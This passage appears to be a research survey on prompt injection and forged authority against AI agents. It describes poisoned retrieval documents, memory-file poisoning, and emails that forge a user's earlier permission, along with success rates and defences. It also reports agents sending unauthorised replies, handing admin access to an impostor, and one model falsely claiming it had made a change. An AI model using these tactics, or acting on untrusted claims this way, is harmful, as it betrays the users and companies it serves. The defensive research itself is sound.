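Noninterference can also be too weak. Li, Mao and Zdancewic say in *Information Integrity Policies* that it provides a weaker notion of integrity than is needed in practice. For example, the faulty assistant that pays £5,000 for every email satisfies noninterference, because the content of the emails doesn't affect the payment.

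The argument does cover the sorting program, but people trust that program because they can prove that it returns the same names in alphabetical order, whatever list it receives. An attacker can change the names but cannot make the program delete a file or send an email. Training a language model does not produce a proof like this, and the same network that reads a supplier's price also chooses the next tool call.

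It is also easier to say how data should influence a sorting program than a language model, because the data should affect only the order of the names. When a language model assesses a CV, the candidate's experience should affect the decision and flattery should not, but both appear as sentences in the same document. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, note that forbidding all influence "would rule out ordinary question answering". They propose that a text's meaning may affect a model's decisions about using tools, but that irrelevant differences in its encoding may not.

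Practical security systems make similar compromises. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a theory of information flow for agents, notes that most mechanisms for controlling information tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, because a program may finish on some inputs and run forever on others. Systems often relax their guarantees further to stay usable, and the paper recommends that reviewers scrutinise those relaxations.

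Given the objection, the fact that untrusted text influences a model doesn't necessarily make it insecure. But the argument still rules out a useful model that untrusted text cannot influence at all.

### What follows about precedence

Let R(s) be the set of outputs that some untrusted text can produce when the trusted instructions are s. For a model that makes no random choices, noninterference means that R(s) contains exactly one output. The influence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the size of R(s). Precedence means that every output in R(s) is also in P(s), the set of outputs that the trusted instructions permit.

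The argument from usefulness shows only that R(s) has at least two members, all of which may be permitted. Suppose the company will accept any of its eight suppliers, and ordinary software treats any answer from the model other than those eight names as no choice. An attacker who writes a clever enough quote may be able to pick any of the eight, which is the full 3 bits of influence. Precedence still holds, because the company allowed every possible result. Both premises are true in this case and so is precedence, so the premises cannot refute it.

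An argument against precedence would also need the premise that some untrusted text leads to a forbidden output. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) come close to supplying it in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. They proved that many building blocks of modern networks can produce any output, given the right input. One common block rescales its input, transforms the result, and adds the original input back. The transformed part is bounded, so the right input can bring the sum to any value.

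Jiang and Haghtalab proved that the standard attention mechanism does not have this property by itself. They also stress that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it efficiently. That would reassure a company worried about practical attacks, but a single bad text is enough to break precedence, even if no one can find it efficiently.

The larger gap is that the blocks take in lists of numbers that can vary continuously, while an attacker who sends an email can supply only the lists that correspond to actual tokens. These are a tiny part of all possible lists, so the input that would produce a forbidden payment may not correspond to any text a person could write.

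## False facts, forged approvals and persuasion

Many defences against prompt injection look for orders hidden in untrusted text, but an attacker often does not need one. The attacker can state a false price on a web page, report an approval that nobody gave in an email, or argue in a sales pitch that the user will lose money by waiting. In experiments, false facts and forged approvals have steered models very often. There is less evidence that argument alone can steer them.

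### Steering a model without giving it an order

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two messages from a website that sells airline tickets for £100. The first tells the reader to ignore the site's competitors even if they are cheaper. The second promises to refund 90% of the price three days later. The second message contains no command, but if the promise is a lie, it could also lead an agent looking for cheap tickets to overpay. Schlichtkrull calls the lie an "attack by content" and argues that software trained to find hidden commands will miss it.

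Grammar doesn't reliably show which texts are instructions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, planted a sentence urging readers to choose an invented restaurant. The sentence is an imperative, but restaurant reviews are full of imperatives, and an agent can reasonably read them as opinions. The sentence "The department head has approved this" contains no command, but it can lead an agent to release a payment.

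It is more useful to ask what would have to be true for the agent to be right to go along with the text.

- If the text is an order, its writer would have to be entitled to give it.
- If it states a fact, the fact would have to hold.
- If it claims authority, someone entitled to decide would have to have made the decision it reports.
- If it argues for an action, the action would have to serve the user for the reasons given.

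By this test, the refund offer is a false fact, while telling the agent to ignore competitors is an order. An example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is harder to classify. An email asks an assistant to confirm a meeting and warns that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. The warning is a factual claim, but it matters only because losing the client would hurt the user, so the email is an argument that rests on a factual claim. Most arguments need some factual claims, and a liar can make them up.

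A forged message from the user is harder still. Suppose a stranger's email appears to quote the user giving the assistant permission to send replies. If the user had written those words, they would be a trusted instruction that the assistant should follow, so the lie is about who wrote them. The refund assistant already has an instruction, and a forged approval gives it only a false fact. But if the user asked only for a summary, a forged permission to reply supplies the instruction itself, and an assistant that acts on it lacks instruction integrity.

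### False facts in search results

Much of the research on false facts concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's context. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants documents in the collection. As *TRIS* (2026) explains, each planted document had one part that made the search find it and another that led the model to the attacker's answer. With five such documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

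PoisonedRAG assumed that the attacker could add documents to the collection and knew which question to target. Zhang and colleagues dropped both assumptions in a study of deep-research agents, which split a user's question into many web searches and write a report with citations. An attacker cannot predict these searches, but the researchers found that related questions kept leading the agents to the same few pages, many of them on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia where anyone can write. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, pages written by ordinary users made up 17–23% of what three open-source agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

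To test the attack without changing the real web, the researchers then altered the search results before they reached the agents, adding as few as 13 words to the snippet from a single page. The search returned that snippet in 57–76% of runs, depending on the topic. When it did, 38–51% of the reports named whatever the attacker was promoting. In a run about Mexican food in Austin, the report listed the invented restaurant alongside real ones, described it as "highly recommended", and cited the altered Reddit page.

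Longer documents did not weaken the attack much. When the agents received whole Reddit threads and the planted text made up at most 4% of each, 30–53% of reports still named the attacker's choice. The attack was less effective on 460 risky questions about dietary supplements, where altering one page led the reports to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

Getting a restaurant mentioned among several others is a modest success. Zhang and colleagues also could not run the full attack on commercial products from OpenAI and Google without planting false text on the live web. Their test of defences is more relevant to whether a useful model can be immune. Removing all user-written pages from the search results stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple software for spotting unusual text did not reliably find the planted sentences, because they look like ordinary recommendations.

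### Whether models check what they read

Schlichtkrull tested whether models would reject misleading documents by themselves. In each of 60 fictional scenarios, a model was helping a user with a task, such as finding a charity, when a search returned a misleading document. The model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents, with Claude Sonnet 4 passing on the fewest. Nearly every model passed on the fake charities nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten misleading health documents.

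Models did much better when Schlichtkrull added a sentence refuting the document or a warning about its source. The refutation lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 90% to 45%, the warning lowered it to 25%, and the two together lowered it to 6.7%. The combination brought the rate to zero for eight of the 19 models.

These results make the defence look better than it is, for two reasons. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations knowing that the documents were misleading, whereas the best automated fact-checkers of the time judged only 60–65% of real claims correctly. The score also counts only the misleading documents that a model passes along, so a model that rejected every document would score perfectly.

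Recognising a misleading document may not be enough either. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave deep-research agents documents that other models consistently classified as misleading, and the agents still sometimes endorsed the false conclusions in their final reports. The authority of the source and the style of presentation mattered, but adding more misleading documents after the first had little effect. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

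Models resist false claims best when they can work out the truth for themselves. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), simulated users pushed eight models towards wrong answers in 17,276 conversations. The models almost never gave up well-established facts. On logic puzzles, they gave in more often when refuting the wrong answer took more clues. On the hardest puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle themselves and 3.5% when they could. The researchers also ran two models with maximum reasoning, and in those runs neither gave in on any puzzle.

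That is encouraging for questions a model can settle by thinking, but thinking longer won't help the refund assistant determine whether the department head approved a train fare.

### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied forged authority with 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair had the same realistic business text except for one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, the sender only said that an automated reply would be fine. Both emails mentioned the assistant, so that the word "assistant" wouldn't reveal the attack, and neither used common prompt-injection phrases, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions.

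The researchers first ran two detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to flag prompt injections. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a random email with a false claim of authority a higher suspicion score than a random email without one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

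Meta had not trained the detectors for this task, so their failure doesn't show that software cannot tell the two versions apart. A classifier trained on these pairs might well learn to spot claims of prior approval, but it would flag true claims along with false ones because the email contains the same words either way.

The researchers then tested how Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, and a version of it trained to resist prompt injection would respond to the emails. When the user asked only for a summary, the researchers counted any reply as unauthorised. In other tests, the user asked the assistant to reply where needed. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

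| Model | Summary only, neutral clause | Summary only, claim of authority | Replies allowed, neutral clause | Replies allowed, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Safety-trained version | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The safety-trained model sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails with a false claim of authority, compared with 54.0% for the original model it came from. The false claim itself raised the rate by only 4.2 percentage points in the original model and 3.1 in the safety-trained one. Both models mostly failed by replying when the user had asked only for a summary, with or without the false claim.

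### Why the safety training didn't help

To train the safer model, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025, *Meta-SecAlign*) took examples that paired an instruction with some data, and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. In one example, the instruction asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The training made the model more likely to give the recipe and less likely to discuss yoga.

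This works well against attacks similar to the training examples. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions for agents, the attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. But a forged approval is very different from an unrelated question about yoga, so the method may not work as well against it. Chen and colleagues also state that their method assumes the system has already marked which input to trust, and that it offers no protection when the agent must decide this itself.

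That explains why the training might not help, but not why the safety-trained model sent more emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed responses to familiar attack patterns, or been based on a simpler setting in which outside text should never prompt an action. Another possible explanation is that the training made the model better at using its tools, so it may also use them more often when it shouldn't. In Chen and colleagues' logs, the original Llama model often failed to produce a working tool call on some ordinary tasks, and the training largely fixed this. No experiment has separated these explanations.

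Neither the original model nor the safety-trained one sent any emails when tested on 4,300 more conventional injections, which people had written for a public competition. The researchers had also asked both models to report anything suspicious, and the safety-trained model flagged only 54.6% of the injections, compared with 89.8% for the original. Its training had taught it to ignore injected text, which may have made it less likely to mention that text to the user.

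The assistant's system message included instructions to send emails when appropriate, judging by the user's instructions, policies it was certain about and common norms of communication, and to do so without asking the user first. Under those instructions, confirming receipt of a contract is a less obvious breach than it would be for an assistant told to do only what the user explicitly requests. This makes the experiment an awkward test of precedence, which requires a permitted set that depends only on trusted instructions. If the instructions permit whatever is "appropriate", the model has to infer the limits, and it may use the stranger's email to do so.

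### An attacker that gets feedback

In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an attacker improve its emails. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the attacker and the email assistant. The user had again asked only for help that involved reading, such as a summary. The attacker could read the assistant's system message. After each failed email, another model judged how the assistant had interpreted the claim of authority and gave the attacker feedback. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 emails, and it won if any email made the assistant send a reply.

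The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Without this optimisation, the original emails from the paired dataset had succeeded in 0.67%, or one in 150.

Most of the successful emails included a forged earlier message from the user, so the permission seemed to come from the user. The assistant could not check where the quoted words came from. In one case, the assistant identified the original email as a prompt injection in its written reasoning. After the attacker rewrote the email, the assistant described the forged permission as something the user had explicitly stated.

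The gap between 96.7% and 0.67% reflects two advantages the attacker had over the original emails. It had up to 45 attempts per scenario instead of one, and it used better tactics from the start because the researchers had advised it to present the permission as coming from the user. The tactics seem to explain much of the gap, since the attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. An assistant that resists a clumsy forgery almost every time may therefore fail against a good one on the first try.

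The researchers also sent the best emails, unchanged, to three models they were not written for. The emails succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Attacks made of strange strings of characters often fail to transfer between models because they exploit quirks of a particular one. A convincing forgery can transfer because it exploits an assistant's lack of information, and all four assistants lacked the same information.

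### When the system supplies the answer

Forged authority was much less effective when trusted software indicated to the model whether someone had permission. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as customer-support agents. A simulated customer asked to change the email address on an account, which company policy allowed only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Without that confirmation, the customer tried other means, such as claiming to hold a position of authority, saying that others agreed, citing a source or repeating the demand.

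Five of the seven models never made the change without confirmation, in 960 conversations each. They also carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests, so they weren't refusing everyone. One of the five was Llama-3.3-70B, which had sent unauthorised replies to about half of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails.

The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes in 36% of the conversations where an unconfirmed customer claimed authority, but in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B rarely made an unauthorised change, but it refused half of the confirmed customers and falsely told another fifth that it had made a change.

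The two experiments differ in several ways, so the difference in their results can't be traced to a single cause. For example, the customers in Basta and colleagues' experiment followed a script and could not learn from their failures. Still, the results suggest that a clear rule, tied to a message that outsiders cannot write, protects a model better than asking it to judge what is appropriate. The rule also makes the permitted set depend only on trusted information, as precedence requires.

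### Arguments about what is best for the user

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried to isolate the effect of argument. They told the attacker not to invent quotes or claim that the user had agreed to anything. It could argue only from values, such as the harm the user might suffer if the assistant did nothing. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases, but the attacker often broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed. The researchers therefore treat this result as qualitative. It shows that arguments can contribute to an attack on some models, but not how often they would succeed alone.

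Arguments may matter more when the agent's job is to form an opinion. One example from Qu and colleagues is a set of product reviews designed to make a shopping agent misjudge quality. Such reviews, like the flattering sentence in a submitted paper, can mislead an agent without triggering a forbidden tool call.

There is some evidence that models respond to features of an argument that have nothing to do with its merits. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) studied agents that tried to persuade each other, and found that they often treated longer messages as more convincing even when the content was weak. Padding doesn't change the right answer, so a model swayed by it lacks judgment integrity. Explicit reasoning made the models harder to persuade but also more persuasive, so it helps both the defender and an attacker who uses a model to write the arguments.

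In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent on one topic could affect its work on another. The agent first gave its opinion on a controversial subject, such as online privacy. It then read either an argument for the opposite view or neutral text, and the researchers asked it to commit to a position. Finally, it did an unrelated coding or web research task. Most experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

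Agents that had read a persuasive argument spent 56% longer on web research than agents that had read neutral text, visited 16.3% more domains, and finished the coding tasks in about half the time. But they behaved much like a third group that had read no extra text, and the neutral text produced the unusual behaviour. Web research took an average of 96 seconds for the persuaded group, 83 for the group with no extra text and 61 for the neutral group. On coding, the times were 25, 21 and 51 seconds respectively. The difference between the persuaded and neutral groups is therefore not clear evidence that an irrelevant argument can change an agent's behaviour.

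Two other results make persuasion a doubtful explanation. Agents showed broadly similar effects whether or not they changed their minds, and the settings where they were easiest to persuade did not reliably show larger changes. Individual runs also varied so much that the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

In a simpler test, the researchers told the agent just before a web task that it believed or disbelieved some unrelated claim. Agents told that they believed it averaged 3.2 searches, and those told that they disbelieved it averaged 4.4. This is better evidence that irrelevant text can alter how an agent works. The effect falls far short of letting an attacker choose what the agent does, but it could leave a user with a less thorough report and no sign of the cause.

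### Training models to accept only good persuasion

Models could avoid some of these problems by ignoring everyone who disagreed with them, but they also need to accept corrections. Researchers have tested this trade-off by training some models only to resist persuasion, and others to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, they generated several possible replies and continued the debate from each one. A reply scored well if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, some of which kept a right answer under pressure while others gave up a wrong one. Balanced training used equal amounts of both kinds.

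They tested the trained models on new debates. In half of them, the model started with the right answer and its opponent argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model started with a wrong answer and its opponent argued for the right one. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B finished with the right answer.

| Training | Started right | Started wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
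| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion nearly destroyed its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep its right answers, apparently because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all. Smaller models showed a simpler trade-off. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same training raised the share of right answers it kept from 27.1% to 54.7%, but cut the share of corrections it accepted from 59.2% to 19.4%.

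Balanced training made the two Llama models better at both resisting false claims and accepting corrections, so a model can be easy to correct without being easy to fool. Mistral-7B became much better at resisting but slightly worse at accepting corrections. A separate test contained only attempts to misinform, which tends to favour models that resist more. On that test, the large Llama model adopted 22.7% of the false claims after balanced training, compared with 15.1% after training only to resist.

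Basta and colleagues used a method from psychology to separate stubbornness from good judgement. They gave each model questions that it consistently got right and questions that it consistently got wrong, and had a simulated user push for a different answer. Let H be the share of valid corrections that the model accepts, and F the share of invalid ones. The model's ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

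where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A model that accepts everything equally often has a d′ of zero, however stubborn or gullible it is. One that accepts 84% of valid corrections and 16% of invalid ones has a d′ of about 2.

Two versions of GPT-6 scored highest, between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Ministral scored below 0.9. Llama-3.3-70B accepted nearly every challenge, right or wrong, so its score could not be estimated reliably. When the user cited a textbook that the model could not consult, five of the seven models accepted challenges more readily, and four became worse at telling valid corrections from invalid ones. More forceful wording had little additional effect.

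Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. When the user claimed expertise, the instruction cut Llama's acceptance of wrong answers from 97% to 11%, but also cut its acceptance of right answers from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna accepted fewer answers of both kinds and got no better at telling them apart. Only Llama did get better at this, partly because it had accepted almost everything before. The pressure in these tests came from users, not third-party text, so models trained to give users more weight might respond differently to a web page.

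*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) expresses the goal as two requirements. If someone adds a claim of authority while the question and evidence stay the same, the model's answer should not change. If the evidence changes to support the opposite view, the answer should change too. These requirements are compatible as long as the claim of authority is separate from the evidence, as when someone cites a professor's title to support a sum that the model can check.

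In the refund assistant's case, the sentence reporting the department head's approval is both a claim of authority and the only evidence in the email that the refund should be paid. Balanced training does not obviously help here. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined why their trained 8B model changed its answers, they found that it compared the probabilities it assigned to the old and new answers. That works for trivia because the model has often learned something relevant, even when its first answer is wrong. But its training contains nothing about whether a particular employee's train fare was approved this morning.

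## When an attack and an honest message look the same

If an honest employee and a dishonest one send the refund assistant the same words, and the assistant has nothing to check them against, it has to treat both emails the same way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built a theorem on this observation. The theorem shows what an agent must give up in that situation, but not how often agents will face it.

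### What the agent observes

In the theorem, when the world is in state w, the agent observes O(w) = (z(w), u(w)). The verified part, z(w), is what the agent's checks have confirmed, such as that an email came from an employee's own account. The unverified part, u(w), is everything else the agent observes, including the sentence about the department head. Together they contain all the information the agent has when it decides, including its memory, earlier messages and tool results.

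How much an agent can verify depends on which checks it can run and how many resources it may use on them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this combination a verification configuration. An assistant that can look up approvals in a database has a different configuration from one that cannot, and the theorem applies to each configuration separately.

As in the definition of outcome correctness, ok(w, a) is 1 when action a is appropriate in state w and 0 otherwise. Two states w⁺ and w⁻ form an indistinguishable pair for action a if they meet four conditions:

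- The action is appropriate in w⁺, so ok(w⁺, a) = 1.
- The action is inappropriate in w⁻, so ok(w⁻, a) = 0.
- In w⁻, an attacker who wants the action could have produced the unverified part using only the inputs under their control, and the verified evidence doesn't rule it out.
- The agent observes the same thing in both states, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

The two identical £300 claims described earlier fit this definition if the assistant can verify only which account sent the email. The department head approved the claim in w⁺ but not in w⁻, and the action is paying the claim.

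### The proof

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the action after observing what it observes in w⁺. Since it observes the same thing in w⁻, it acts with probability p there too. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p in w⁻, and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p in w⁺. These add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two probabilities must be one half or more. If the agent never chooses at random, p is either 0 or 1, so the agent either always falls for this attack or always blocks this honest request.

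The theorem doesn't involve how often each state occurs, so "one half" is not an error rate. If only one such email in a thousand is a forgery, an assistant that pays them all does the right thing 99.9% of the time. It still fails completely in w⁻, and that failure matters to someone who wants a guarantee against every attack.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add a corollary about changing the checks. If every configuration available to the agent leaves at least one indistinguishable pair, the agent faces the same trade-off for some action whichever configuration its owner picks. The pair can differ between configurations. For instance, signed approvals might settle whether the department head agreed but leave the assistant unable to tell a real receipt from a fake. The corollary assumes, but does not prove, that every configuration leaves such a pair.

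### What makes an action appropriate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian define "appropriate" using a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004) introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. Under this theory, sharing information is acceptable as long as it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a churchgoer may confess to a priest, but the priest may not repeat the confession to anyone else.

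*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent or a judge's warrant.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five headings to an agent's actions. For a refund, the sender is whoever wrote the email, the recipient is the account that gets the money, the interests at stake are the company's, the type is a payment, and the transmission principle is the department head's approval. An attacker can forge that approval, which would make the payment appropriate if it were real. Even an agent that gets all five right must judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can influence that judgement with false reasons.

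A yes-or-no label simplifies Nissenbaum's original theory. She writes that norms can be implicit, approximate and different across cultures, and she chose "appropriateness, not correctness" as the standard because it reflects a compromise between many interests. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu had already argued in *Position* (2025) that research on language models tends to use the theory without its basic tenets.

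That complaint would not invalidate the proof, which works for any rule that approves an action in one state and forbids it in the other, including a company's expenses policy. But the choice of rule can determine whether such a pair of states exists. If the policy forbids any refund without a signed approval, paying an unsigned claim is wrong in both w⁺ and w⁻, so they no longer form a pair. An employee with a genuine but unsigned approval then has to get it signed.

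### When paying is the best policy

Suppose that paying an honest claim automatically saves the company £15 of staff time, while paying a forged one loses it £300. Taking £15 as one unit, an honest payment is worth 1 and a forged one costs 20. Refusing counts as 0. If f is the share of forgeries among emails that look the same to the assistant, the average value of paying one is

(1 − f) × 1 − f × 20 = 1 − 21f.

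This is positive when f is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 2%, paying gains an average of 0.58 units per email, so the best policy is to pay every time, and every forgery of this kind succeeds. At 10%, paying loses an average of 1.1 units per email, so the best policy is to refuse them all, although nine out of ten are honest.

Choosing at random whether to pay doesn't help while f stays fixed. An assistant that pays with probability p earns p × (1 − 21f), which is highest at p = 1 when f is below the threshold and at p = 0 when f is above it. The company's best choice may therefore be an assistant with a 100% attack success rate on these emails. A security test that counted only successful attacks would give it the worst possible score.

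The company can also raise the threshold. If a forged payment costs L units, paying is best while f is below 1/(1 + L). Capping refunds made without further checks at £60 would reduce L from 20 to 4 and raise the threshold from 1 in 21 to 1 in 5.

### When forgers respond

The share of forgeries is unlikely to stay at 2% once people learn that the assistant pays every time. As more employees try forgery, the share passes 1 in 21, and the company does better by refusing everything. Forging then becomes pointless, so the share falls and paying looks better again.

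Suppose a successful forger gains £300, and each attempt costs £30 on average in effort and the risk of punishment. Forging is worthwhile only if the assistant pays more than 10% of the time. With enough potential forgers, neither they nor the company have a reason to change their behaviour when the assistant pays 10% of these emails and exactly 1 in 21 is a forgery. The assistant then leaves 90% of honest claims unpaid, and the company gains nothing on average from the emails it does pay.

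The company can do a little better by announcing that it will pay slightly less than 10% of these emails and sticking to it. Forging then loses money, so only honest claims arrive, and the company earns about 0.1 units from each. It can do much better if audits catch and punish enough forgers that an attempt costs more than £300 on average. The assistant can then pay every email, and nobody gains by forging one.

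Such audits come too late to help the assistant tell the two emails apart, so the theorem still applies to each decision. They help by making w⁻ rarer. They are useful against employees, whom a company knows and can dismiss, but much less useful against strangers who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost.

### Removing a pair

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem does not prove that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. If the agent learns from a trusted check whether the action is appropriate, the two observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to that pair.

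The department head's digital signature is one such check, because a forged approval arrives without it. *AgentDID* (2026) describes a way for AI agents to prove their identities. It proves that even an attacker who controls the network and some of the other agents has only a negligible chance of passing as someone else, assuming the underlying cryptography is sound. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every prompt and linking it to the one it came from, so that an attacker would have to break the cryptography instead of finding clever wording.

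Even so, a signed text can be false. *HDP* (2026) describes a protocol for recording which human authorised an agent to act, and states that the protocol does not prevent prompt injection at the level of meaning. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that a signature can help very little. A coding agent had to choose between two software packages, one of which had a false sentence added to its description by its publisher, such as a claim that the other package was no longer under development. The agent chose the package with the false description in all 72 cases. When the researchers attached a valid signature to that description, the agent still chose the package in 69. In half of its replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

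Louck and colleagues proposed checking whether a publisher has "standing" to make a claim. Under this rule, publishers may describe their own packages but not the state of a competitor's. Software can look up who owns a package without determining whether the claim is true. Using this check to decide which descriptions to alter stopped 130 of 131 previously successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest selections. On thirteen other models, deleting the sentences that failed the check reduced the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%. When the researchers labelled each description as its publisher's own statement but removed nothing, the attack still succeeded 72 out of 72 times.

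The standing check is still subject to the theorem. Sometimes a competitor's package really is out of development, and saying so would be a useful warning. The check deletes that warning whether it is true or false, so it always blocks the honest request. This does little harm here because publishers rarely write about their competitors, and the check flagged only 0.9% of ordinary pairs of descriptions. The check also doesn't address other cases where an attack and an honest message look the same. For example, it doesn't stop a publisher from lying about its own package, because the publisher has standing to describe it.

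Whether an agent detects an impostor depends on which account details it checks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher on the chat service Discord changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with this person, it saw that the account's permanent user ID was unchanged and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation. It deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. Writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions would have let it tell the two people apart on Discord, but an agent that works across many services may have no single ID to check.

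Records also help only if attackers cannot write to them. In one attack in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the agent OpenClaw, the attackers wrote a made-up habit of issuing refunds into the agent's memory file. The agent then treated unauthorised batches of refunds as routine. An assistant that checked claims against that file would have wrongly confirmed that such refunds were normal.

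But an honest history can be useful evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a particular sender, who later asked for something outside that permission. Without any earlier exchanges, three models carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of these requests. After seeing up to ten legitimate requests from the same sender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out only 7.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 carried out about 24%. All three still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests.

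The assistant could also ask the department head before paying, as careful firms phone a supplier before changing its bank details. Suppose each question costs £3 of the department head's time, or 0.2 units, and the answer is always right. At a forgery rate of 2%, asking is then worth 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78 units per email, compared with 0.58 for paying without asking. With these figures, asking is the best policy when between 1% and 80% of such emails are forged. The answer has to arrive by a route that the attacker cannot use, because otherwise it would be as unverified as the original email.

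### A limit on any reader

Nothing in the proof is specific to language models. A human clerk with the same email and records would face the same trade-off, and so would a computer of unlimited power. The theorem cannot show that language models are worse than people at this task, or that some other design would do better. It also applies to databases, where a parameterised query stops a visitor from deleting a table of users but still lets the visitor type somebody else's name.

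Intelligence helps when the evidence differs in a way a careful reader could notice, or when the reader knows something that rules out one of the two states. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied this with agents that look for ways to exploit security flaws in software. The agents consulted articles about similar flaws, and the researchers planted articles containing false claims. The agents nearly always rejected a false claim when the source code in front of them contradicted it. When only background knowledge could expose the claim, the result depended on the model. Every model tested accepted false claims about how outside software behaves when it runs, which it could not check against the code or its own knowledge.

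Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on claims about eleven real security flaws. It rejected the false claims about three famous flaws and accepted the claims about seven recent ones. The remaining claim was about Redis, a database program. An older model had accepted it, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it. In the theorem's terms, Opus 4.6 could rule out w⁺, the state in which the claim was true.

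The neat division between the three kinds of claim is weaker evidence than it looks, because Park and colleagues sorted the real flaws partly by whether the model had accepted the claims. Some of the failures were also avoidable. On five practice challenges, the agents always accepted the false claims until the researchers told them to separate what they could verify from what they could not. Acceptance then fell to about zero, because the agents went back to relying on the source code. None had tried to check the exact version of the software or run a test.

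Siu and colleagues argue that taking account of context resolves the trade-off between security and usefulness, which seems to contradict the theorem. In their example, "delete file with ID 13" is a legitimate clean-up in one context and sabotage in another. The contexts differ in who gave the order and what the user wanted done, so an agent that knows both can act correctly each time. But their definition of context includes the true state of the agent's environment, and they rely on ideal functions to identify where each instruction came from. An agent would need this information to act correctly, and the theorem is about an agent that doesn't have it.

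### Whether such pairs will become common

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable pairs of attacks and honest messages to become more common. They argue that as models get better at resisting familiar injections, attackers will turn to claims the agent cannot check. Attackers can invent endless contexts, and each verification method covers only some of them. They conclude that a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between doing too much and doing too little.

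The prediction about attackers is plausible, and a forged message that works on one model often works on others. But if models stop falling for crude injections, forgeries will make up a larger share of successful attacks even if their number stays the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also used scenarios written for their experiments, which cannot show how often a deployed agent encounters an attack and an honest message that look the same.

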